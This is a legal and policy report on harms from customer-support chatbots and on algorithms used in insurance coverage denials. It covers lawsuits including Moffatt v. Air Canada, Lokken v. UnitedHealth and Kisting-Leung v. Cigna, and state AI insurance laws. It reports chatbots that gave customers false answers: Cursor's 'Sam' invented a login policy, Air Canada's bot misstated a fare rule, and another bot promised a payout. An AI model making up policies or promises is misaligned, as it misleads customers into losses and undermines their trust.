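Customers of banks and other companies seldom lose as much as patients do, but the software can cause their losses more directly. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when they wrote to customer support, a bot signing as "Sam" replied that the logouts were expected under a new login policy, which did not exist. According to eWeek, the email said Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription."

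Users posted the answer on public forums, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote that the company had no such rule and was investigating a bug. Automation caused the false answer, as it did when Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's fares. An employee might also have guessed wrong, but would have been more likely to ask a colleague about a policy nobody had announced. The human-sounding signature gave customers less reason to doubt the reply. The error was easier to find because users could compare their experiences on the forums, which a bank customer who gets a wrong answer in a private chat usually can't do.

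Banks' use of chatbots has produced a wider range of complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected examples in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). One customer, whose credit card payment was due that day, described being sent round "in an endless loop with no way out" and expected a late fee. Another wanted to dispute a debt he said he didn't owe, but the collector's chat kept telling him to log in to an account he didn't have. Someone locked out of an account would face the same obstacle. A third customer, while waiting to refinance a mortgage, spent two weeks trying to reach a person about a credit report that lenders apparently could not open.

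Bots can also fail to recognize that a customer is trying to use a legal right. The CFPB warned that some bots recognized a dispute only if the customer used particular words. In one complaint, a chat service promised to open a dispute and credit the customer's account within 48 hours. A week later there was no dispute on record, and a second promise wasn't kept either. The customer calls the responders "agents," so they may have been people following a script rather than a bot.

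The same doubt applies to many accounts of support loops. Sally, who took part in a Commonwealth Fund focus group, said her insurer transferred her back and forth, nobody answered the phones she reached, and she waited two or three days for calls that didn't come. She did not mention a bot. Understaffed phone lines trapped customers long before chatbots did, so automation causes this harm only when it replaces a working way to reach a person. Where the phone line was already failing, a bot may change little, or may help people with simple questions.

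A company can gain when its chatbot keeps a customer in a loop, even though the customer loses money. The CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per conversation. If one customer in every 100 ended up paying a $30 late fee, the bank would save $70 on those conversations and collect $30 more, and neither amount would appear as a cost of the chatbot. The bureau also noted that automated systems may be less likely than employees to waive a fee.

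The bureau's complaints are selected examples, so they can't show how common these problems are. In a survey the bureau cites, 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a person afterward. But half of the respondents to the 2026 Gartner survey said generative AI made their dealings with companies easier. Neither survey measured fees, missed deadlines or other losses.

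The CFPB's chatbot report is still useful as a record of complaints, but it no longer indicates what the agency is likely to pursue. The report remains on the CFPB's website, but the agency has labeled its announcement of the report as archived and possibly outdated. Under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025. It also dismissed or withdrew from nearly 20 legal actions, according to its semiannual report. The chatbot report is on neither the active nor the withdrawn list in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, probably because it was research rather than guidance.

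In 2023, much of the industry used bots with fixed menus or keyword lists, which the CFPB considered a particular problem for people with limited English. A customer who writes "they took my money two times" may not trigger a rule that looks for "duplicate charge." Current language models can handle many more phrasings and languages, so this problem is probably less severe where companies have replaced their old bots. But a fluent answer in the customer's language can still be wrong, and a customer who can't read the English policy can't easily check it.

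Evidence about customers with disabilities is scarcer, and the effects probably differ from person to person. Text chat suits many deaf customers better than a telephone line. But a voice bot may not understand someone whose speech was affected by a stroke, and a chat window that closes after two minutes of silence can shut out someone who types slowly. A company could look for such failures by asking customers with different disabilities to complete the same ten tasks with the bot and with an employee. It is unlikely to find these failures in overall satisfaction scores, because people who can't use the bot rarely reach the rating screen.

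### Quicker approvals and round-the-clock answers

The clearest benefit of support bots is that they are available when employees are not. A customer who notices a missing bank card at two in the morning can lock it immediately through a chatbot such as Capital One's Eno. Waiting for the phone line to open would give a thief several more hours to use the card. Such requests suit automation because the customer knows what needs to be done and can check that it was.

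In healthcare, the best evidence of benefit comes from software that helps doctors prepare prior authorization requests. In *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*, Chen, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) studied 6,551 cases at a group of radiation oncology clinics. After the clinics began using software that gave staff real-time authorization information, the average denial rate was 65% lower and the median time to authorization was 34% shorter. A 34% reduction would shorten a two-week wait by nearly five days, which could matter if delays of one to three weeks affect survival.

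The study did not randomly assign patients or clinics to the software, and some of the researchers work for a company that sells authorization technology. Some of the fall in denials could have come from doctors choosing treatments they knew the insurer would approve. That would help patients if the approved treatment worked equally well, but not if the doctor gave up on a better one. Tracking patients' survival and side effects would show which had happened.

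Insurers can also shorten waits by requiring authorization less often. More than 50 of them promised reforms in June 2025, and in their first progress report they claimed an 11% reduction in the services that need approval, according to AcademyHealth. Few patients will benefit if those are services that doctors rarely order. A patient whose treatment no longer needs approval avoids both the wait and the risk that a program or a reviewer will wrongly refuse it.

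## Lawsuits over automated denials and chatbot answers

People who lose money or medical care because of an automated mistake can sue. In the clearest win so far, a Canadian airline passenger recovered C$650.88. Patients suing over much larger losses have spent about three years on preliminary questions, and no court has ruled on whether software made the decisions they are challenging.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

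Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after traveling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied within a week of booking. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

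Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body, which treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). A customer who alleges this must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, its statement was wrong or misleading, the company was careless in making it, the customer reasonably relied on it, and this caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The damages appear to be C$20 too low, because the fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88.

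Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission." Rivers wrote that the bot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was available through the link, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

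Moffatt had unusually good evidence, including a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and had also asked an employee by telephone what the reduced fare would be. Air Canada defended itself badly, relying on its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, without giving the tribunal the relevant pages. A customer would find it harder to win against a company that produced a clear clause limiting its responsibility for chatbot answers.

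Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, without learning how the bot worked. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal scholars that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, doubted that a small-claims court would write the rules on AI and corporate liability. Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling has still been influential. More than two years after it, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) used it in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* to introduce the question of chatbot liability to South African companies.

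### Later rulings on false AI answers

Two German courts have since held companies liable for what their AI systems told the public. A Hamburg court ruled against the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after the chatbot falsely claimed that an association received government money, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that linked two publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, and called the summaries Google's own statements, according to Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026). Google plans to challenge the judgment and says most of its summaries are accurate, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026).

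A similar argument failed in China. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and its answer described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, the chatbot's reply promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the answer was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI system has no legal standing of its own. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that the chatbot's promise therefore did not bind the developer, which would be liable for a false answer only if it was at fault.

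Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but the user won only against Air Canada. Rivers treated the bot's answer as the airline's own, while the Hangzhou court found that nobody with authority had made the promise. Air Canada could also have checked its bot's answers against the refund rules it wrote, whereas the developer of a general chatbot can't check every possible statement about every university.

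The German cases concerned damage to the reputations of people and organizations the AI described. None of the three later rulings involved a support bot that misstated its company's terms to a customer, so Moffatt remains the closest precedent for that situation.

### Appealing before suing

A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing facility can't sue as easily as Moffatt did. In Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth, the suit over naviHealth's nH Predict tool, the patients first had to explain why they had not finished their appeals.

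The Medicare Act normally requires patients to go through every level of appeal and get a final decision before they sue. This exhaustion requirement lets the Medicare system correct its own mistakes and gives the court a record prepared by people who know the program. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2025), none of the patients had completed all four levels of appeal. They argued that they were challenging the way UnitedHealth made decisions rather than the denials themselves. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled that the requirement still applied because the dispute arose from denied benefits.

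Judge John Tunheim nevertheless excused them for two reasons. First, later payment could not repair the harm to patients who had gone without care and allegedly got worse or died. Second, the patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached the last stages. If so, a patient could hardly ever get the final decision she needed to sue. If the hip patient from the first section won her appeal and received another denial three days later, she would be back at the first level.

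Tunheim had to accept the allegations as true at this stage. The legal basis for the exception is also open to dispute. Courts disagree about whether patients must also show that their claims are wholly separate from the request for benefits, and Tunheim found that these claims were not. UnitedHealth listed exhaustion among the 23 defenses in its March 2025 answer.

### Preemption and the promise in the policy

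The second obstacle in the case was preemption. The patients brought seven claims under state law. Until 2003, the Medicare Act overrode only state rules that were inconsistent with federal ones. Congress then removed that condition, so the Act can override even a state rule that requires the same thing as the federal one.

Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims on this ground. Three relied on statutes in Oregon, Minnesota and California that essentially require insurers to use reasonable standards and judge claims promptly and individually, but federal rules already cover how Medicare Advantage plans make those decisions. The claim that UnitedHealth acted in bad faith failed for the same reason, since the court would have had to decide whether using nH Predict was reasonable. The claim that UnitedHealth had unjustly enriched itself failed because it depended on what Medicare requires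 plans to cover.

The other two claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract, survived because UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The court could decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise by reading the documents and finding out who made the decisions, without setting any standard for Medicare plans. Tunheim later clarified that the patients could sue only over breaches of the terms in those documents.

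The suit therefore depends on wording that UnitedHealth chose. If the documents had said that software might make some decisions, the patients would have had little to argue. The ruling also changes what the patients have to prove. UnitedHealth may have kept its promise if a doctor read the whole file and made a serious medical mistake, but may have broken it if a doctor signed a prediction without reading it, even if the denial was medically correct.

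### Getting the insurer's documents

The patients also need evidence of what happened inside the company. UnitedHealth asked the court to consider first whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, hoping the answer would end the suit. The court refused because the facts about those patients overlapped with the facts about everyone else.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce much of what the patients wanted. Besides documents on the tool's design and on staff evaluation, pay and discipline, the order covers:

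- the names of the people who developed nH Predict
- the members of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board and their documents on the tool
- the savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- government investigations into its use of AI for post-acute claims

The patients did not get information on the company's overall profits, or the tool's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines. UnitedHealth argued that the requests about the tool's development rested on a "faulty premise," saying that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left that question for later.

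The source code was withheld because Elkins was not persuaded that it was relevant to a claim about who made the decisions, not because it was a trade secret. The code might well have been relevant to the bad-faith claim, which would have required the court to ask whether relying on the tool was reasonable. Preemption thus limited the evidence as well as the claims, and the patients may be able to prove, without ever testing how accurate the predictions were, that UnitedHealth followed them.

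Secrecy still limits what the public learns, because companies often give confidential documents to the other side's lawyers on condition that nobody else sees them. Georgetown Law's docket lists a joint motion on sealed documents in February and another sealing order in July. If the board's records showed that staff had worried about the tool, the patients' lawyers could use them in court without other patients learning of them.

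A judge gave UnitedHealth an extra month, until April 29, to produce records after the company cited the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting files going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

Public accounts sometimes misstate the status of the UnitedHealth lawsuit. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) corrected social media posts that had presented the suit as breaking news. Potter, a critic of the industry, also wrote that UnitedHealthcare covered Gene Lokken's rehabilitation until "an algorithm determined he was done," but no court has found that an algorithm made that decision.

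### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients can sue only if they have "standing," which requires an injury they can trace to the conduct they are challenging. Three of the people who sued Cigna over PxDx, its system for comparing procedures with accepted diagnoses, did not meet this requirement.

Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Christina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow said that PxDx had led Cigna to deny their claims. Cigna submitted a statement from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, that their claims had not gone through PxDx. The plaintiffs called Cigna's evidence speculative but had none of their own. On March 31, 2025, 20 months after the suit began, Judge Dale Drozd of the federal court for the Eastern District of California ruled that the three lacked standing (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

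The principle is reasonable, since a tool that never handled a patient's claim can't have caused its denial. But a denial for lack of medical necessity may look the same to the patient whichever program or person handled the claim. Moffatt knew a chatbot had given the false answer and had a copy of it, while Cigna's patients had to infer from news reports that PxDx might have been involved, and only Cigna's records could confirm it.

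The other plaintiffs got further. Their health plan required a medical director to make decisions on medical necessity. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors control PxDx. Drozd rejected an interpretation that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button," and let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to the plan's members. Drozd found Cigna's interpretation to be an abuse of discretion, even though courts often defer to a company's interpretation of a plan it administers.

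Reed Smith, a law firm that advises health plans, thinks the court effectively decided the merits of this claim. According to the firm, a different result is unlikely because Cigna asserted that its medical directors adopted the software's recommendations without reviewing the underlying records. But Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so later evidence of what the doctors did could still change the outcome.

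In August 2026 another plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the case. Lawyers for both sides signed the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which ended only his individual claims and includes no reason for the dismissal. Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remain as named plaintiffs on behalf of a proposed class of other members.

### The limits of an ERISA claim

ERISA also limits what patients with employer coverage can win. Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because the plan terms they cited were too general to show that Cigna owed them the money. Some claims were also filed after the deadlines in the plans. The plaintiffs can still ask for an order changing how Cigna reviews insurance claims.

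Suppose a worker's plan wrongly refuses a $3,000 scan she can't afford. Doctors find her illness late, so she needs longer treatment and loses $50,000 in wages. Under ERISA she can generally seek the scan or its cost, an order against the plan, and sometimes her lawyer's fees, but not the lost wages or compensation for her suffering. Rivers, by contrast, set out to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the chatbot's mistake.

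The limit also makes it harder to find a lawyer. A lawyer who takes a third of the award would earn at most about $1,000 if the award covered only the cost of the scan, unless the court made the plan pay the lawyer separately.

### Suing as a group

Patients with small claims can share the cost of a lawsuit by suing as a class, but a judge must first certify that their cases have enough in common. Their lawyers also need a reliable way to identify the class members. In March 2026, patients suing UMR, the UnitedHealth claims administrator, over HIV prevention care failed on this point. Their expert had inferred from claims data why doctors ordered certain tests, and the judge did not consider that a reliable way to identify who had received the care, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026).

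Cigna's patients may have an easier time showing that an algorithm was used in their denials. Cigna told the court that three people's claims had not gone through PxDx, so it can presumably also identify from its records the claims that did. This is harder for the UnitedHealth patients, because a prediction could have influenced the date of a review without appearing in the decision to stop paying.

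The plaintiffs also have to show what the breach cost them. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids examining each denial. It describes a "price premium," the extra amount that members paid for a plan because they believed clinicians would make the decisions. If the court put the premium at $3 a month, a member of two years would receive $72, whether or not UnitedHealth had ever denied her care. A million such members would receive $72 million in total, but $72 would cover little of the roughly $150,000 that one family says it paid for a nursing facility. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore propose ordinary damages for breach of contract as an alternative.

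UnitedHealth has raised the "filed-rate" doctrine as a defense. The doctrine generally stops courts from awarding damages when doing so would mean second-guessing a price filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS that determine members' premiums. The patients cite an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not apply because the company in that case had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. They also objected that UnitedHealth raised the defense more than a year after the deadline for changing its answer. The *Minute Entry* (Elkins, 2026) shows that Elkins allowed the late defense on September 1, 2026.

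A similar suit against Humana, which also used naviHealth, is at the same stage in the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky. Humana asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction and failure to state a valid claim, according to the court's opinion in *Estate of Joanne Barrows v. Humana, Inc*. Georgetown Law's docket shows that the court ruled in August 2025 and that Humana answered the complaint the next month, so at least part of the case survived.

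| Case | Tool | Suit filed | Motion for class certification due | Patients' final reply due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken v. UnitedHealth | nH Predict | November 2023 | December 31, 2026 (set in May) | April 5, 2027 (set in May) |
| Barrows v. Humana | nH Predict | December 2023 | October 15, 2026 | April 13, 2027 |
| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna | PxDx | July 2023 | October 15, 2026 | February 24, 2027 |

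The UnitedHealth dates come from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), which also set a target of around December 6, 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. These dates will probably be pushed back, because in September Elkins gave the patients another month for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest. Another scheduling order followed on September 18. The Humana dates come from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Estate of Joanne Barrows v. Humana Inc* (2026), and the Cigna dates from Drozd's *Minute Order* (2026).

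### The insurers' defense

In *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025), UnitedHealth said that the allegations were unfounded and that medical directors make the decisions. The contract claims will be weak if the company's records show that doctors read the files and often decided against the tool's predictions. Using a tool to help schedule reviews does not necessarily break a promise that physicians will decide.

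Preemption also has a practical purpose, because insurers would find it hard to run a national program like Medicare Advantage if every state could set its own standard for the same coverage decision. The argument is less convincing when a patient asks only for what the insurer promised in writing, which is why Tunheim let the contract claims continue.

Cigna says that most patients pay nothing extra after a PxDx denial. If so, many members of the proposed class may have lost no money, although they could still have an interest in changing the process.

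The insurers' best argument may be that the missing review did not cause every denial. Suppose doctors signed 100 denials without reading the files, and a careful review would have rejected 85 of those claims anyway. All 100 patients missed the review they were promised, but only 15 lost benefits they were owed. Identifying those 15 would require examining every file, and differences between the files give the insurer a reason to oppose a class action. The price-premium theory avoids this problem by treating the promised review as something members paid for, even if it would not have changed the result.

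### Reaching the maker of the tool

The current cases barely test how a court would divide responsibility between an insurer and the company that built its software. naviHealth is a defendant in the UnitedHealth suit, but UnitedHealth owns it, and Tunheim treated the companies as one in his ruling. The patients in the Humana case sued only Humana, although naviHealth belongs to its competitor UnitedHealth. In Moffatt, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot, and the decision does not mention an outside supplier.

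A patient who sued an independent software company over its tool could not easily use the arguments that have worked so far. The UnitedHealth and Cigna rulings both rely on written promises in health plans, and the software company has usually promised the patient nothing. She could instead sue for negligence, but she would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care even though she was never its customer, that it designed or tested the tool carelessly, and that this caused her denial. The company would reply that it supplied an estimate and a licensed doctor made the decision. In a Medicare Advantage case, it might also argue that federal law preempts the claim.

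The maker's own plans could weaken that defense. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents including any that show whether nH Predict "was designed to supplant physician decision-making." A maker that advertised fewer doctor reviews, or knew that its customers followed its predictions automatically, would have a harder time claiming that it expected doctors to catch mistakes. It would have a stronger defense if it had warned customers about the tool's error rate and told them not to use it for denials.

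The Labor Department sued UMR, a contractor, directly under ERISA because it was deciding claims, even though employers funded the plans. By the same reasoning, a vendor that issued denials for an insurer could face a suit that a vendor supplying only a score might avoid.

The maker may also end up paying through its contract with the insurer. If a court awarded a patient $30,000, the insurer could try to recover it from the maker. But if their contract capped the maker's liability at $10,000, the insurer would bear the remaining $20,000. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whose essay Heaton discusses, argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. The patient could then sue the insurer without first working out whether the fault lay in the model, the data or the way staff used the model, and the two companies would settle between themselves how to divide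 the cost.

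## Laws and regulators' rules on automated decisions and support

The patients suing UnitedHealth and Cigna rely on their plan documents and general benefits law. Since the insurers denied their claims, federal regulators and at least a dozen states have adopted rules specifically for software used in coverage decisions.

RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists 13 states with such laws, seven of which acted in 2026. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds Minnesota, and Indiana has a narrower law on reduced payments. Connecticut's place on the RISE Health list is doubtful. The *Tracker* from Public Citizen, a consumer group, shows four bills there that failed in 2025 and none that passed, and the state's comptroller was still asking for a law in September 2026. A fair count for late 2026 is therefore between 12 and 15, depending on whether these three states are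 included. In October 2025, Public Citizen had found only five enacted laws among the 57 entries it was tracking.

### A clinician's decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, became the model for several other states. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), the law bars software from refusing, delaying or changing a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity, even when those grounds are only part of the reason. Only a licensed clinician competent in the medical issue may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would break this rule.

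One state agency enforces the law for managed care plans and another enforces it for health insurers. The managed care regulator can fine a plan for each failure, and Reed Smith (2024) warned its clients that violations may also bring criminal penalties. But the law sets no minimum review time and does not require a log of the documents the doctor opened, so a regulator would need the insurer's internal records to prove a violation.

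Other states limit software in different ways.

| State | Limit on software in denials | Another duty on insurers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Open the tool to state inspection | September 2025 |
| Nebraska | May not be the sole basis | Disclose AI use to the state, doctors, members and the public | January 2026 |
| Washington | May not be the sole means | Report each year on AI-aided denials | June 2026 |
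| Iowa | May not be the sole basis | Name the criteria used in each denial | July 2026 |
| Alabama | Must take account of the individual patient | Certify each year how they guard against bias and error | October 2026 |
| Colorado | A professional must review a denial before it goes out | Audit accuracy periodically | January 2027 |
| Georgia | May not be the sole basis | Have a licensed provider approve each denial | January 2027 |
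| Utah | The reviewer must use independent medical judgment | Publish approval and denial figures | January 2027 |

The difference between "solely" and "partly" matters most when a program recommends a denial and a doctor agrees after reading its summary. Where the law forbids only decisions based solely on software, the doctor's signature may make the denial lawful. In Texas, whether the denial is lawful depends on whether recommending it counts as "partly" making the decision. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) interprets the Texas law as allowing AI only for administrative support and fraud detection, which would rule out such recommendations. The AMA reports that the law permits those two uses but doesn't say whether it forbids others.

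Utah addresses the problem more directly by barring reviewers from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. That wording covers draft denials from nurses, like the ones Debby Day described at Cigna, as well as those from software.

None of these laws clearly covers software that decides which requests a doctor sees. Under California law, a tool may not "delay" care on medical grounds, and an eviCore-style cut-off makes some patients wait. But an insurer could argue that the cut-off only assigns work to reviewers, who cause any delay.

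### Attention to the individual patient

A federal rule that CMS issued in 2023 requires Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. It took effect in January 2024. In February 2024, CMS issued guidance on how the rule applies to algorithms, using an example very similar to nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

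The process UnitedHealth describes, in which a doctor applies Medicare's criteria to each patient, would satisfy this guidance. The guidance leaves open whether a plan may use the prediction to choose the day the doctor reviews the case. CMS can audit and penalize plans, but Mello and colleagues point out that the federal standards don't require plans to have any process for ensuring compliance.

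California requires a tool to consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances and bars it from relying "solely on a group dataset." Almost any predictive model could meet the second requirement, because a program that compares a patient with six million others still uses her age, diagnosis and physical function, even if it has no data on the infection that will delay her recovery.

Another part of the California law may protect patients better. A health plan can't stop care that is already under way until it has told the treating doctor and the doctor has agreed to a suitable care plan. This would help the hip patient from the first section more than two days' notice and a telephone number, but she belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, so federal rules apply instead.

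### Disclosure of AI use

According to Mondaq, Nebraska requires companies that carry out utilization review to disclose their use of AI separately to the insurance department, to providers, to "each enrollee" and on a public website. The department can then ask questions, and doctors can learn that an insurer uses AI. But if an insurer sends every member the same general notice, a patient still can't tell from it whether AI affected her own denial.

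California's disclosure rules are more useful in an individual dispute. A plan must describe its use and oversight of these tools in its written policies and give those policies to anyone who asks. When it refuses a request, it must also give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible, so the doctor can call and ask what that clinician read.

Federal reporting rules focus on outcomes. The prior authorization rule that CMS issued in 2024 requires Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and federal Marketplace insurers to publish yearly figures on approvals, denials, successful appeals and waiting times. These figures combine all medical services, exclude drugs and do not show whether software was used. A plan could therefore double its denials of nursing care with little change in its published denial rate, as UnitedHealthcare's overall figures from 2019 to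 2022 suggest.

Mello and colleagues want regulators to require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they applied them and what resulted. Washington's yearly reports on AI-aided denials come closest to this. Their value will depend on how insurers classify a denial that a doctor signed after one program sorted the file and another summarized it.

### Tests for error and bias

California requires insurers to review a tool's performance periodically and revise it "to maximize accuracy and reliability." The law sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no testing method, and the published summaries of Alabama's and Colorado's laws mention neither. An insurer could compare its tool's decisions with its own past denials, find that the two agree 97% of the time, and report high accuracy without learning how often either was wrong.

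Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that federal regulations from 2024 apply this ban to tools for prior authorization and medical necessity. Insurers must continually check their tools for the risk of discrimination and reduce it.

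This duty may reach further than the state laws. If any part of a company that mainly provides or administers health coverage receives federal money, the duty applies to all of the company's operations. An insurer that sells subsidized individual plans therefore seems to owe the duty even when it runs a self-funded employer plan. The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the duty, but patients who suspect bias rarely have the data on other patients needed to show it.

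Federal regulators and Colorado have also dropped or narrowed some rules on bias. In late 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring Medicare Advantage plans to ensure that their automated systems treated members equitably. The Trump administration did not finalize the proposal and left any further AI requirements to future rulemaking. In May 2026 Colorado repealed much of its broad 2024 law on AI discrimination. According to Manatt Health, the replacement no longer requires impact assessments from companies that use AI, and largely exempts organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Those organizations include health insurers, which must still comply with Colorado's separate law on utilization review.

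KFF reports that some have suggested a stricter option, under which the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate coverage algorithms before insurers could use them, as it does with AI in medical devices. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. It would be difficult to apply to a tool like eviCore's, because the same model approves more or fewer people depending on each client's cut-off.

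### Inspection by regulators

Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a utilization review tool at any time, and California's regulators can examine tools during audits. Inspection overcomes the secrecy that has slowed the lawsuits, since an agency can ask for a document without first showing a judge that it is relevant. The agency still needs staff who can interpret what they receive. In June 2026, Maryland added a simpler trigger for an investigation. Its insurers must report their adverse decisions every quarter, and the commissioner can investigate a significant rise. Like the audits that the Senate investigators proposed, this method would miss an insurer whose denial rate had always been high.

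For home and motor insurance, the main rules come from a model bulletin that state commissioners adopted through NAIC in 2023. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026, according to KFF. The bulletin covers all state-regulated insurance and every stage from pricing to claims and fraud detection. Under the bulletin, insurers should have written policies on AI, control the risk of harm to customers, and be ready to give regulators their test results and audits, including those for tools bought from vendors.

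The bulletin mostly explains how existing law applies to AI, so its force depends on that law. If a fraud score delays an honest homeowner's claim for three months, the regulator must still find a breach of the state's ordinary rules on prompt and fair claims handling. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) defends this reliance on existing law against federal preemption.

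To make these examinations more consistent, the NAIC has written the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, the common set of questions mentioned in the first section. Twelve states agreed to try it in 2026. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. An examiner can start with the first part and ask for the others only where the answers suggest a risk to customers. Insurers identify their own high-risk systems, so an insurer that saw a fraud score as a way of assigning staff might leave it out.

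### Plans and refusals the laws leave out

State AI laws generally do not cover people in self-funded employer plans, the largest group of privately insured Americans. KFF expects ERISA to override state rules on AI in claims review for these plans, as it does most state insurance law.

The federal law ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF found no federal guidance on what that means when the review involves software. The Labor Department could issue such guidance under existing law. *Establishing a National Framework for AI-Influenced Health Insurance Coverage Decisions* (Patrick and Adamala, 2025) proposes that Congress amend ERISA to require disclosure of AI use, a clinician responsible for each denial, and records that independent auditors can check.

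An employer that funds its own health plan could also demand these protections in its contract with the claims administrator. In September 2026, Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). A private company could ask for similar terms, though a small employer has less bargaining power than a state, and stricter review may raise the plan's costs.

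The laws also focus on medical necessity. A program may still refuse a claim because the policy excludes the service, the facility is outside the network or a form lacks a code. Some of these refusals require no medical judgment, but they can be just as wrong. If an insurer's directory wrongly lists the hip patient's nursing facility as out of network, a rule requiring a doctor to review medical denials won't help her.

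Some states have begun to regulate downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a simpler service than the doctor billed. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding a claim based solely on AI without a health professional's review. Illinois will require human review of every downcoding decision from January 2028. These laws mainly protect doctors' income, but they may also help patients whose doctors would otherwise stop accepting the insurer.

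A law's definition of AI can also leave gaps. Nebraska's limit applies to an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm," according to Mondaq. It may not cover a list of accepted diagnoses like the one in PxDx, even though using such a list can lead to more denied claims than using a sophisticated model.

### The conflict over federal preemption

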